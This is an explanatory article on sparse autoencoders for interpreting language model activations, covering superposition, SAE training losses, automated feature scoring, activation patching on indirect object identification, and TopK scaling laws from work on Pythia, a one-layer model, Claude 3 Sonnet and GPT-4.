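# Sparse autoencoder features: decomposing language model activations into interpretable units

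## What a sparse autoencoder does to a language model's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few parts chosen from a very large stock. Researchers train SAEs on language models because the raw internal state is a long list of numbers with no evident meaning, and they hope people can interpret the parts. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer how neural networks compute their outputs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) motivate the work by noting that companies deploy AI systems that make decisions for reasons nobody understands, and that an analyst looking for those reasons needs smaller units to study one at a time.

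### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind GPT-4 and Claude, two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the vector at each position separately. The model then converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

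Each layer of a language model computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector at a token's position equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models (512 in Pythia-70M, one of the models Cunningham and colleagues studied) and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the vector a model holds at one layer for one token, and an SAE takes activations as its input. Researchers often take them from the residual stream and sometimes from inside the MLP layers.

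The simplest way to read an activation is one number at a time. Inside an MLP layer, these numbers are the neurons. A nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect training to align concepts with individual neurons, and some neurons do respond to a single recognisable thing. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an analyst learns very little from knowing only that it is active.

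Single numbers in the residual stream are even less informative, because the stream's axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

### Two hypotheses about how activations store concepts

If single numbers are the wrong units, directions may be better ones. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept that a model represents (French text, say, or a mention of a dog) corresponds to a direction in activation space, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of whatever concepts are present:

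x ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here x is the activation, each v is the direction of one concept, and each a is the strength of that concept on the current token, which is zero if the concept is absent. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) split the hypothesis into two claims, that activations break down into independently understandable pieces and that these pieces are directions. Neither claim requires the model itself to be linear. Detecting that a passage is sarcastic may take many layers of nonlinear computation. Only the last step, multiplying the sarcasm direction by the degree of sarcasm, has to be linear.

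Some of the evidence that models store concepts as directions comes from word embeddings, vectors that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as though gender and royalty were directions that can be added and subtracted. The architecture of the network is another reason to expect directions. Most of its arithmetic is linear, and a neuron in the next layer can detect a concept stored as a direction in a single step, by taking a dot product (multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results).

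A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably keeps track of far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that the model stores the extra concepts along directions that are nearly perpendicular. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Because they overlap slightly, they cause interference. When one concept is present, a readout along any overlapping direction picks up a little of it, as if other concepts were faintly present too. The errors stay tolerable as long as concepts are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping concepts then seldom occur together.

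Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial input quantities, of unequal importance, into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. When the quantities were seldom zero, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each quantity was zero 80 percent of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs with opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

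The case for SAEs assumes that both the linear representation hypothesis and the superposition hypothesis are true. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) introduces the method as the natural one "if one believes these hypotheses". Superposition requires the concepts involved to be represented linearly, but a model with fewer concepts than dimensions could represent them linearly without superposition.

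Polysemantic neurons prompted the idea of superposition, but they do not prove it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a simple counterexample. If two neurons each represent one concept, rotating the concepts' directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both concepts. The directions are still perpendicular, so the concepts do not interfere with each other.

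Bricken and colleagues found another way that neurons can become polysemantic, even where superposition is impossible. A model might have a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive concepts, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the best achievable prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

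Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) tested the hypotheses more directly in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. They fitted sparse sums of directions to activations from several families of small models, including BERT and GPT-2. By their measure, the activations were much sparser than random Gaussian vectors, as expected if the hypotheses were at least roughly true. Even with a good average fit, some concepts could still be represented in another format. Shi and colleagues cite work in which days of the week and months of the year lie around circles in a plane, though they add that how to interpret the circles is still disputed.

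### The two maps and the loss

An ordinary autoencoder learns to copy its input to its output through a narrow middle layer, and in doing so it learns a compressed code. The middle layer of an SAE is usually wider than the input, often many times wider, and training pushes most of it to zero on any given input. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain the intuition: a whole body of text may touch on a great many concepts, while a single sentence contains only a few. The network consists of two maps:

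z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The upper line is the encoder. W_enc is a matrix with one row per feature. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation x with each row, adds an offset from b, and applies ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result, z, is the code, a list with one entry per feature. The lower line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each column by its entry in z, then adds the results together with a constant vector b_dec. The total, x̂, is the reconstruction of x. A feature is one unit of the code together with the direction it adds when active, and the full set of directions is the dictionary.

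Apart from the constant, the decoder's output has the same form as the sum in the linear representation hypothesis, with entries of z in place of the strengths and columns of W_dec in place of the concept directions. Researchers hope that training will make the two sums match term by term, so that each feature corresponds to one concept, but the equations don't guarantee this.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets so as to minimise, over a large sample of activations,

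loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the squared length of the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. The right-hand term is the L1 norm of the code (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ makes the code sparser but the reconstruction worse. Ideally, researchers would penalise the number of non-zero entries, but that number changes in discrete jumps and provides no useful gradient for training, so they use the L1 norm instead. The L1 penalty also shrinks the active values, a side effect that the later TopK design avoids by keeping only the k largest entries.

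With the loss as written, an SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making every entry of z smaller and every column of W_dec longer. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of each column. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each entry's penalty by the length of its column.

Training the SAE does not change the language model. Researchers run the model over ordinary text, record its activations (Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion) and train the SAE on them. They do not specify in advance which concepts the features should represent. Afterwards, a person or another language model describes each feature by inspecting the passages on which it is active.

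The loss goes back to sparse coding, a theory from neuroscience. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field represented patches of natural photographs as sums of learned patterns. They minimized reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity spread across many patterns. The learned patterns were much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Their algorithm already allowed more patterns than the input has dimensions, as superposition requires.

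The older sparse coding methods search for the best code separately for each input, whereas an SAE encoder computes its code in one pass. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE, though it is the weaker method, partly because it scales to billions of activations. They also worried that a more thorough search might recover concepts that the language model itself cannot extract from its activations. An SAE encoder closely resembles an MLP layer, so the two should be about equally able to separate concepts.

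### How researchers describe a trained SAE

Dictionary size is the number of features. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for one MLP layer of 512 neurons. L0 is the number of features active on a token, usually averaged over many tokens.

The squared error of a reconstruction can only be judged relative to the size of the activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) divides the mean squared error by the error from always guessing the average activation. The resulting normalised reconstruction error is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for an SAE no better than that guess. Variance explained is one minus the normalised error. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions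 explained at least 65 percent of the variance. The size of an SAE's dictionary can overstate how many features it uses, because some may be dead, meaning they never activate over a long sample of text.

Low L0 and low reconstruction error together don't guarantee meaningful features either. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary whose directions fill the space densely. Such an SAE could reproduce any activation perfectly with a single active feature, but it would reveal no structure.

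### An example with three directions

A case small enough to work by hand shows where a code of this kind succeeds and where it breaks down. Take three directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two different directions is −½. In this example, the encoder and decoder both use these three directions, and every offset is zero. The SAE then has three features for two dimensions.

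| Input | Dot products with w₁, w₂, w₃ | Code after ReLU | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2w₁ | 2, −1, −1 | (2, 0, 0) | 2w₁ | 0 |
| w₁ + w₂ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5(w₁ + w₂) | 0.25 |
| w₁ + w₂ + w₃ | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

With one concept present, all the interference is negative, so ReLU removes it and the SAE recovers the input exactly. With two concepts present, each lowers the other's dot product by half a unit. The right two features activate, but at half their proper strength, so the reconstruction points in the right direction at half the correct length. Because the input has length one, the squared error is 0.25. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this reconstruction but make the previous input's wrong, because that input's code would become (4, 0, 0).

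The reconstruction error in the bottom row is zero, but the three directions are 120 degrees apart and cancel, so the input is the zero vector, just as it would be if none of the concepts were present. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder could tell these two cases apart in this arrangement.

Whether these failures matter depends on how often concepts occur together. If each of the three concepts is independently present on 1 percent of inputs, only about 1 in 100 of the inputs that contain any of them contains more than one. If each is present on half of inputs, that share rises to 57 percent, and the code fails on most of the inputs that contain any of the concepts.

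Shi and colleagues calculate the break-even point for an even smaller case, in which two concepts share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Each concept is present with probability p and has strength one when present. Sharing the dimension gives an expected squared error of 2p², because the code fails only when both concepts are present. Reserving the dimension for one concept and treating the other as always absent gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and its relative advantage grows as the concepts become rarer.

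### Three views of what the features are

The example started with known directions, but nobody knows the directions in a real language model, and an SAE will return a dictionary whether or not the two hypotheses hold. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models consist of features in some fundamental sense or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Cunningham and colleagues treat the learned features as estimates of directions that the language model itself uses, so a good enough dictionary would list the model's own units. Peng and colleagues value SAEs as tools for discovering concepts that a researcher could not have named beforehand, which does not require the features to be the model's own units. On the topological view, researchers would do better to study the shape of activation space as a whole, using methods such as persistent homology, which counts the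 loops and voids in a cloud of points.

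## The view that activations are sums of readable features: the first evidence

In 2023, two groups independently reported that SAEs trained on language models find features that people can interpret. Cunningham and colleagues studied small open models, while Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer model they had trained themselves. Both groups argued that a model's activations are sparse sums of many meaningful directions, and that these directions can be found without labeled data.

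### The claim in its holders' terms

Cunningham and colleagues supposed that every activation is a sparse weighted sum of unknown vectors, the "ground truth network features", and they wanted to recover these vectors by learning a dictionary that contains a close match for each. Such a dictionary has to contain the right directions as well as reconstruct activations accurately. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had already argued, in the interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, that many standard tools fail under superposition. Dimensionality reduction methods find at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, whereas sparse coding can find more.

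Bricken and colleagues pointed out that the volume of a model's space of internal states grows exponentially with the model's size, so they saw no way to search that space unless it splits into parts that people can understand one at a time. Cunningham and colleagues described "enumerative safety" as a distant goal. This would require a complete list of a model's features that lets someone guarantee the model will not deceive people or do other dangerous things.

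Bricken and colleagues also gave criteria for a useful decomposition. People should be able to say when each feature is active and how it affects later computation, and the two accounts should agree. Together, the features should explain a significant part of what the layer does. SAE training doesn't use a feature's effect on the model's output, so a sensible effect counts as independent evidence.

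### The models and the dictionaries

Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied the residual streams of two models from the open research group EleutherAI: Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers, and Pythia-410M, which has 24. They trained each SAE on 5 to 50 million activations recorded while the model processed text from the Pile, a large public collection. A training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. Each dictionary had R times as many features as the activation had dimensions, so R = 2 on the 512-dimensional stream of Pythia-70M gives 1,024 features.

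Their SAEs had tied weights: the encoder and decoder share one matrix, so the same direction both detects a feature and adds it to the output. Tying halves the memory needed and makes it clear which direction represents the feature. Bricken and colleagues left the weights untied and found that when several features had similar decoder directions, their encoder directions were further apart, which reduced confusion between the features.

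### Scoring a feature by machine

A dictionary with thousands of features is too big for people to inspect one by one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore borrowed a procedure that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had devised for neurons. One language model describes the feature, another uses the description to predict the feature's activations, and the score is the correlation between prediction and fact. In detail:

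1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Record the feature's activation on every token and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Pick the 20 fragments with the highest activations, show five of them to GPT-4 with the numbers attached, and ask what makes the feature fire.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and have it predict the activation on each token of ten fragments it has not seen. Five are highly activating and five come from a random draw.
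4. Correlate the predictions with the true activations.

Suppose a feature's description is "legal terms" and the text is "the lawyer went to the court". GPT-3.5 might predict activations of 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 8 on the six words. If the true activations are 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 2, the correlation is 0.85, although the feature hardly responds to "court". If the feature instead fires on the word "the", and the true activations are 10, 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, the correlation is −0.50.

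Cunningham and colleagues reported the results for the first five features in their dictionary for layer 1 of the residual stream. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they did not choose these five for their good results.

| Feature | GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | parts of personal names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| 1 | actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
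| 2 | the letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| 3 | the number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| 4 | legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The scores are modest, and the best one belongs to a description that lists several unrelated things. A description can therefore score high by predicting the activations well, even if the feature is not monosemantic. A low score can also come from a poor description of a clear feature. In *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a July 2023 post about an earlier stage of the same project, GPT-4 described one feature as responding to the dollar sign. That description scored 0.38, but the feature also fired on the pound and euro signs, so a broader description would probably have scored higher.

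The mix of fragments also affects the scores. Features fire so seldom that ten random fragments, 640 tokens in all, would usually contain no strong activation, so the team added highly activating ones. The July post reports that this mix gave a misleading result on the residual stream. The learned features scored no better than the stream's raw axes on the mixed sample, but they beat every alternative on the highly activating fragments alone and on the random fragments alone. Some raw axes stay high throughout a passage, such as one made up largely of numbers. A description like "numeric values" then separates that passage from random text and gets a good correlation without predicting anything about which tokens within the passage activate the axis most.

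### Features against other directions

In the main comparison, the team scored 150 features each from the SAE, the raw axes of the residual stream (its counterpart to neurons), random directions, and two older statistical methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the data's distribution is least like a bell curve.

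In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the SAE features scored well above all the alternatives, but their lead shrank with depth. At layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer only slightly better than the baselines. The raw axes did no better than random directions, as one would expect if the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary.

Cunningham and colleagues checked two ways the comparison might have been unfair. An SAE feature is zero until its dot product with the activation passes a threshold, which removes weak, noisy responses that a PCA direction would keep. They therefore limited the number of PCA or ICA directions active at once to the SAE's average, but this closed only a small part of the gap. They also rescored the features and directions using only random fragments. All the scores fell, but the SAE features still scored higher, most clearly in the early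 layers.

It is less clear why the lead disappears in later layers. SAEs may work less well there. The scoring procedure may also contribute, because a late feature often promotes a particular next token, and GPT-4 was given only the text on which a feature fired, not its effect on the output. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) note in *Automated Interpretability* that the neuron scores of Bills and colleagues were generally low and also fell with depth. When OpenAI announced that work, it reported that just over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 scored 0.8 or more. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues later found high error rates even in the most confident of these explanations.

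Dictionaries with fewer features than the activation has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. So although sparse directions scored better than other kinds, the scores are not evidence of superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. The argument for large dictionaries was based on reconstruction, since a larger dictionary of equally readable features accounts for more of the activation.

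In the MLP layers, many features were easier to interpret than neurons, but many others were dead. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features might be active enough to score.

### Editing a name with activation patching

A readable feature could still be one that the model never uses. To test for use, Cunningham and colleagues used activation patching, which overwrites part of a model's internal state during one run with values saved from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. A researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but replaces the activation in one part of the model with the saved one. If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, that part carries information about the landmark. Because the prompts differ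 only in the landmark, the experiment doesn't detect information they share, such as the fact that both are in English.

The direction of copying affects the conclusion. Copying an activation into a run that lacks the behaviour tests whether the activation is sufficient to produce it, while spoiling the activation in a run that has the behaviour tests whether it is necessary. If an output needs both A and B, restoring A alone changes nothing, but spoiling A alone breaks the output. If either one is enough, restoring A alone produces the output, and spoiling A alone leaves it unchanged.

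The task was indirect object identification, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports roughly 80 percent accuracy for GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had explained the behaviour with 26 attention heads, the units that make up attention layers. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether a few SAE features could explain the same behaviour in Pythia-410M.

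They took a base sentence about Alice and Bob, in which the right answer is Bob, and a target sentence with Vanessa in Bob's place. They ran the model on the target and saved the feature activations c̄ at one layer. Then they ran it on the base sentence, computed its feature activations c, and changed the residual stream at each token position i:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + Σ_{j∈F} (c̄ᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ) fⱼ

F is the set of features chosen for editing, and fⱼ is the direction of feature j. If a "Bob" feature had strength 4 in the base run and 0 in the target run, and a "Vanessa" feature had strengths 0 and 3, the edit would subtract four units of the "Bob" direction, add three units of the "Vanessa" direction, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

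The team measured success by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions after the edit and its predictions on the target sentence. The KL divergence between next-token distributions P and Q is Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when P and Q match.

Cunningham and colleagues chose F by adapting ACDC, an algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023). ACDC treats a model as a graph of connected parts and works backwards from the output. At each connection it substitutes the activation from a different prompt, and it deletes the connection if the KL divergence rises by less than a set threshold. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to a flat list of features, as though each contributed independently, and averaged over 50 examples. This gave them an order in which to patch the features, and F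 was the first k. They ordered the PCA components in the same way.

At layer 11, patching SAE features brought the predictions closer to the target than the same number of PCA patches did, and with smaller edits. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the advantage came from sparsity. The SAEs could not match the target completely, because even when F contains every feature, the formula reduces to the target's reconstruction plus the base sentence's reconstruction error, which still contains whatever the SAE failed to capture about Bob. Sparser dictionaries reconstruct less accurately, and they levelled off at a higher divergence.

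The experiment also tests something narrower than the task's name suggests, because it replaces a name while keeping the grammar. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this kind of change shows where the model represents the names themselves. The features that Cunningham and colleagues found are therefore good candidates for representing "Bob" or "Vanessa", but the experiment gives much less reason to think that they compute which person receives the snack.

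Treating the features as independent is a further simplification. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time generally cannot show whether its effect depends on another component. When they tested one link between attention heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for this task, the effect changed by only 2.62 percent of its typical size in the median run. Interactions between features could have made the patching order worse, but Cunningham and colleagues patched the chosen features together, so the divergences they report already include the effects of any interactions.

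### Two features followed through the model

The case studies examined what activated individual features and how those features affected the model's output. One feature fired mostly on apostrophes, and its weaker activations fell on similar punctuation. When the team removed it from the residual stream, the score dropped most for the token "s", the usual continuation in "let's" and in possessives. Other features responded to the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". By contrast, the raw axis that best matched apostrophes responded to different things at different activation strengths. Because the team had searched for an apostrophe feature, the example shows that such features exist but not how common they are.

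The other study traced a feature in the final layer of Pythia-70M that promotes closing parentheses. The team collected 20 contexts in which the feature was at least half as active as its maximum, removed the previous layer's features one at a time, and measured how much the target feature's activation fell. Repeating this layer by layer produced a causal tree, in which earlier features respond to text that often comes before a closing parenthesis, such as dates and acronyms. The target feature is easy to understand from its output, even though the automated scores showed almost no advantage in that layer. This fits the suspicion that the scoring method is partly responsible for that result.

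The dictionary left much of the activation unexplained. Replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so the loss rose by about 0.47. Cunningham and colleagues also saw a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no setting that stood out, and took this as some evidence against a single correct decomposition.

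### A one-layer model in more detail

Bricken and colleagues chose the simplest language model that they felt nobody understood, a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. A feature's effect on the output is nearly linear in a model this shallow, so they could calculate directly which tokens each feature promotes. Their main dictionary had 4,096 features, of which 168 were dead and 292 almost never fired.

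"Towards Monosemanticity" examines a few features closely, including one for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. The feature makes the model more likely to predict Arabic characters, and removing it made the model worse at predicting them. No single neuron matched this feature, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. An SAE trained on a second model, which had a different random start, had a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original Arabic feature.

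Bricken and colleagues said they had picked these features because they were easy to analyse, so they also tested a wider sample. One of them rated 162 features and neurons for interpretability on a 14-point scale, without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form even a hypothesis. Weak activations fitted the interpretations less well than strong ones, perhaps because the learned directions were slightly off. In an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude used descriptions of features and neurons to judge which tokens they promote. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

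To check whether the features reflected only patterns in the text, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the resulting activations. Many of this SAE's features fired on a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. Training the model had therefore given the activations structure that does not come from the text alone.

When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the SAE's output, the model kept 79 percent of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. With their largest dictionary, which had 131,072 features, it kept 94.5 percent. They urged caution about such figures because each further gain may require more additional features than the last.

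They could not say whether this would hold in a large model. Their own model was nearly linear, which made it convenient to study but also a favourable case, and they looked to Cunningham and colleagues' work on deeper models for reassurance. They also worried about compute. An SAE with 100 features per neuron, for one MLP layer 10,000 neurons wide, would have about 20 billion parameters. Many features would be so rare that training might require a substantial fraction of the original model's data, and the SAE could take more compute than the model it was meant to explain. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary for general readers, was optimistic and described the next main obstacle as "engineering rather than science". Within nine months, teams at Anthropic and OpenAI had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

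## Sixteen million features from GPT-4: training recipe and scaling laws

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described an SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. It was 128 times as wide as the largest dictionary in "Towards Monosemanticity". They expected a model with GPT-4's range of abilities to need a very large number of features, but the L1 penalty distorts feature strengths, and in wide dictionaries a large share of features stop activating during training.

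*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* used GPT-4's activations from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network, where a layer should contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. Many of its tests used GPT-2 small, and others used a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture. The text came in passages of 64 tokens. The researchers centred each activation and rescaled it to length one before training the autoencoders.

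### Shrinkage, and how TopK avoids it

Suppose an activation is exactly 2 times one feature's direction, which has length one, and the SAE has already learned that direction. The ideal code for the feature is c = 2. With λ = 0.4, however, training minimises

(2 − c)² + 0.4c

The slope of this expression is −2(2 − c) + 0.4, which is zero at c = 1.8. The loss there is 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76, compared with 0.80 at c = 2. Training therefore settles on 1.8, even though c = 2 would give a perfect reconstruction.

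The code is too low by λ/2, here 0.2, whatever the feature's true strength. A feature with strength 10 loses 2 percent, one with strength 0.3 loses two-thirds, and one with strength 0.2 or less disappears from the code. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that shrinkage need not make the code sparser, since the feature in the example is active at 1.8 just as it would be at 2. They also found that scaling the codes back up after training does not fully fix the problem, because the penalty also affects the directions the SAE learns.

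Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their encoder, based on a 2013 design by Makhzani and Frey, computes a number for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

Here b_pre is a constant vector that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. If four features get the values 3.1, 0.2, 1.4 and 0.9 and k is 2, the code is (3.1, 0, 1.4, 0). The main loss is just the squared reconstruction error, so in the earlier example training minimises (2 − c)² and reaches c = 2. The researcher also sets L0 directly, instead of trying values of λ until one gives the desired sparsity.

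To check trained SAEs for shrinkage, the team froze the decoder, kept the same features active on each token, and searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs, these strengths were higher on average than the encoder's, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them. In TopK SAEs, the corrections were smaller and balanced between increases and decreases. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the accuracy gap between the two designs, so the TopK SAEs must also have had better feature directions or activated better features.

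TopK beat ReLU in the comparisons of sparsity and reconstruction error, and its lead grew with dictionary size. At 32,768 features, TopK did about as well as the Gated design of Rajamanoharan and colleagues.

### Dead features

A feature whose activation is not among the k largest has no effect on the reconstruction, so the reconstruction loss does not update its weights. A feature that never gets into the top k can stay out permanently. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens. When they trained an SAE with 2 million features on GPT-2 small without measures to prevent dead features, up to 90 percent of the features died. Dead features waste compute and make reconstruction worse.

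Two changes to training solved most of the problem. One was to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each feature begins by detecting the same direction that it adds to the output. Cunningham and colleagues had tied the two matrices together throughout training, but here they match only at the start and can then diverge.

The other change was an auxiliary loss, which the team called AuxK. It works as follows:

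1. Compute the main reconstruction x̂ and the error e = x − x̂.
2. Among the features currently flagged as dead, take the ones with the largest values, typically 512 of them.
3. Use these features alone to produce a reconstruction ê of the error.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖², multiplied by a small constant (typically 1/32), to the training loss.

If an activation is (3, 1) and the live features reconstruct it as (3, 0), the error is (0, 1). The auxiliary loss pulls dead features towards (0, 1) until some of them are useful enough to enter the top k. This adds about 10 percent to the training compute. With both changes, only 7 percent of the features in the 16-million-feature SAE were dead.

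Training at this size also required new software. Only k features are active on each token, so the team wrote code that lets the decoder skip nearly all of its columns. In theory, this makes training up to six times as efficient. The encoder gains much less because it must compute a value for every feature to find the largest ones. The team split the largest SAE into 512 parts and processed 131,072 tokens at a time.

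### How error falls with size and compute

With these methods, Gao and colleagues could train SAEs of many sizes and look for scaling laws, formulas relating error to size or compute. They measured the lowest error they could reach with a given amount of compute, much as Anthropic's researchers did when planning the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. Except for the smallest SAEs, this error followed a power law in compute.

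However, they had doubts about this comparison. Loss is a natural measure of success for a language model because people train it for its predictions, but they train an SAE for its features. A wider SAE also has a looser bottleneck, so it can reach a low error more easily even if its features are no better.

They therefore also trained SAEs until the error stopped falling. The number of tokens this took grew roughly as n^0.6 on GPT-2 small and n^0.65 on GPT-4, where n is the number of features. On GPT-4, a dictionary 16 times as large takes about 6 times as many tokens. If the compute per token rises in proportion to n, it needs nearly 100 times the total compute.

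This trend has to break down eventually, because an SAE cannot learn a feature from almost no examples. With k fixed, the average feature is active on a fraction k/n of tokens, so the number of training examples per feature scales as n^0.65/n and falls by about a fifth with each doubling of the dictionary. Compute was a more immediate limit, as the team did not have enough to train the 16-million-feature SAE to convergence.

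With k fixed at 32, larger models in the GPT-4 series needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. A dictionary large enough for one model is therefore likely to be too small for a larger one.

### The joint law

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to the normalised error of the GPT-4 SAEs at convergence, as a function of the number of features n and the number active per token k:

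L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The fitted constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The left-hand term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The right-hand term, known as the irreducible term, does not contain n, so increasing the dictionary size does not reduce it.

At k = 32, ln k is about 3.47. The exponent on n is then −0.017 − 0.042 × 3.47 ≈ −0.163, and the formula simplifies to

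L ≈ 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.199

The table shows the results for about one million (2²⁰) and sixteen million (2²⁴) features, with k = 128 for comparison.

| Active features k | Features n | Term that depends on n | Irreducible term | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2²⁰ | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.356 |
| 32 | 2²⁴ | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| 128 | 2²⁰ | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.277 |
| 128 | 2²⁴ | 0.054 | 0.177 | 0.231 |

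At k = 32, increasing the number of features n sixteenfold reduces the part of the error that depends on n by more than a third, but the total error by only 16 percent. Two-thirds of the remaining error is irreducible. Letting four times as many features activate reduces the error more than increasing n sixteenfold, though each token then takes longer to interpret. Because γ is negative, increasing n also helps more when k is larger.

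The formula gives 0.299 for a fully trained SAE, but the actual 16-million-feature SAE was not fully trained. The formula holds only for small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions in the activation.

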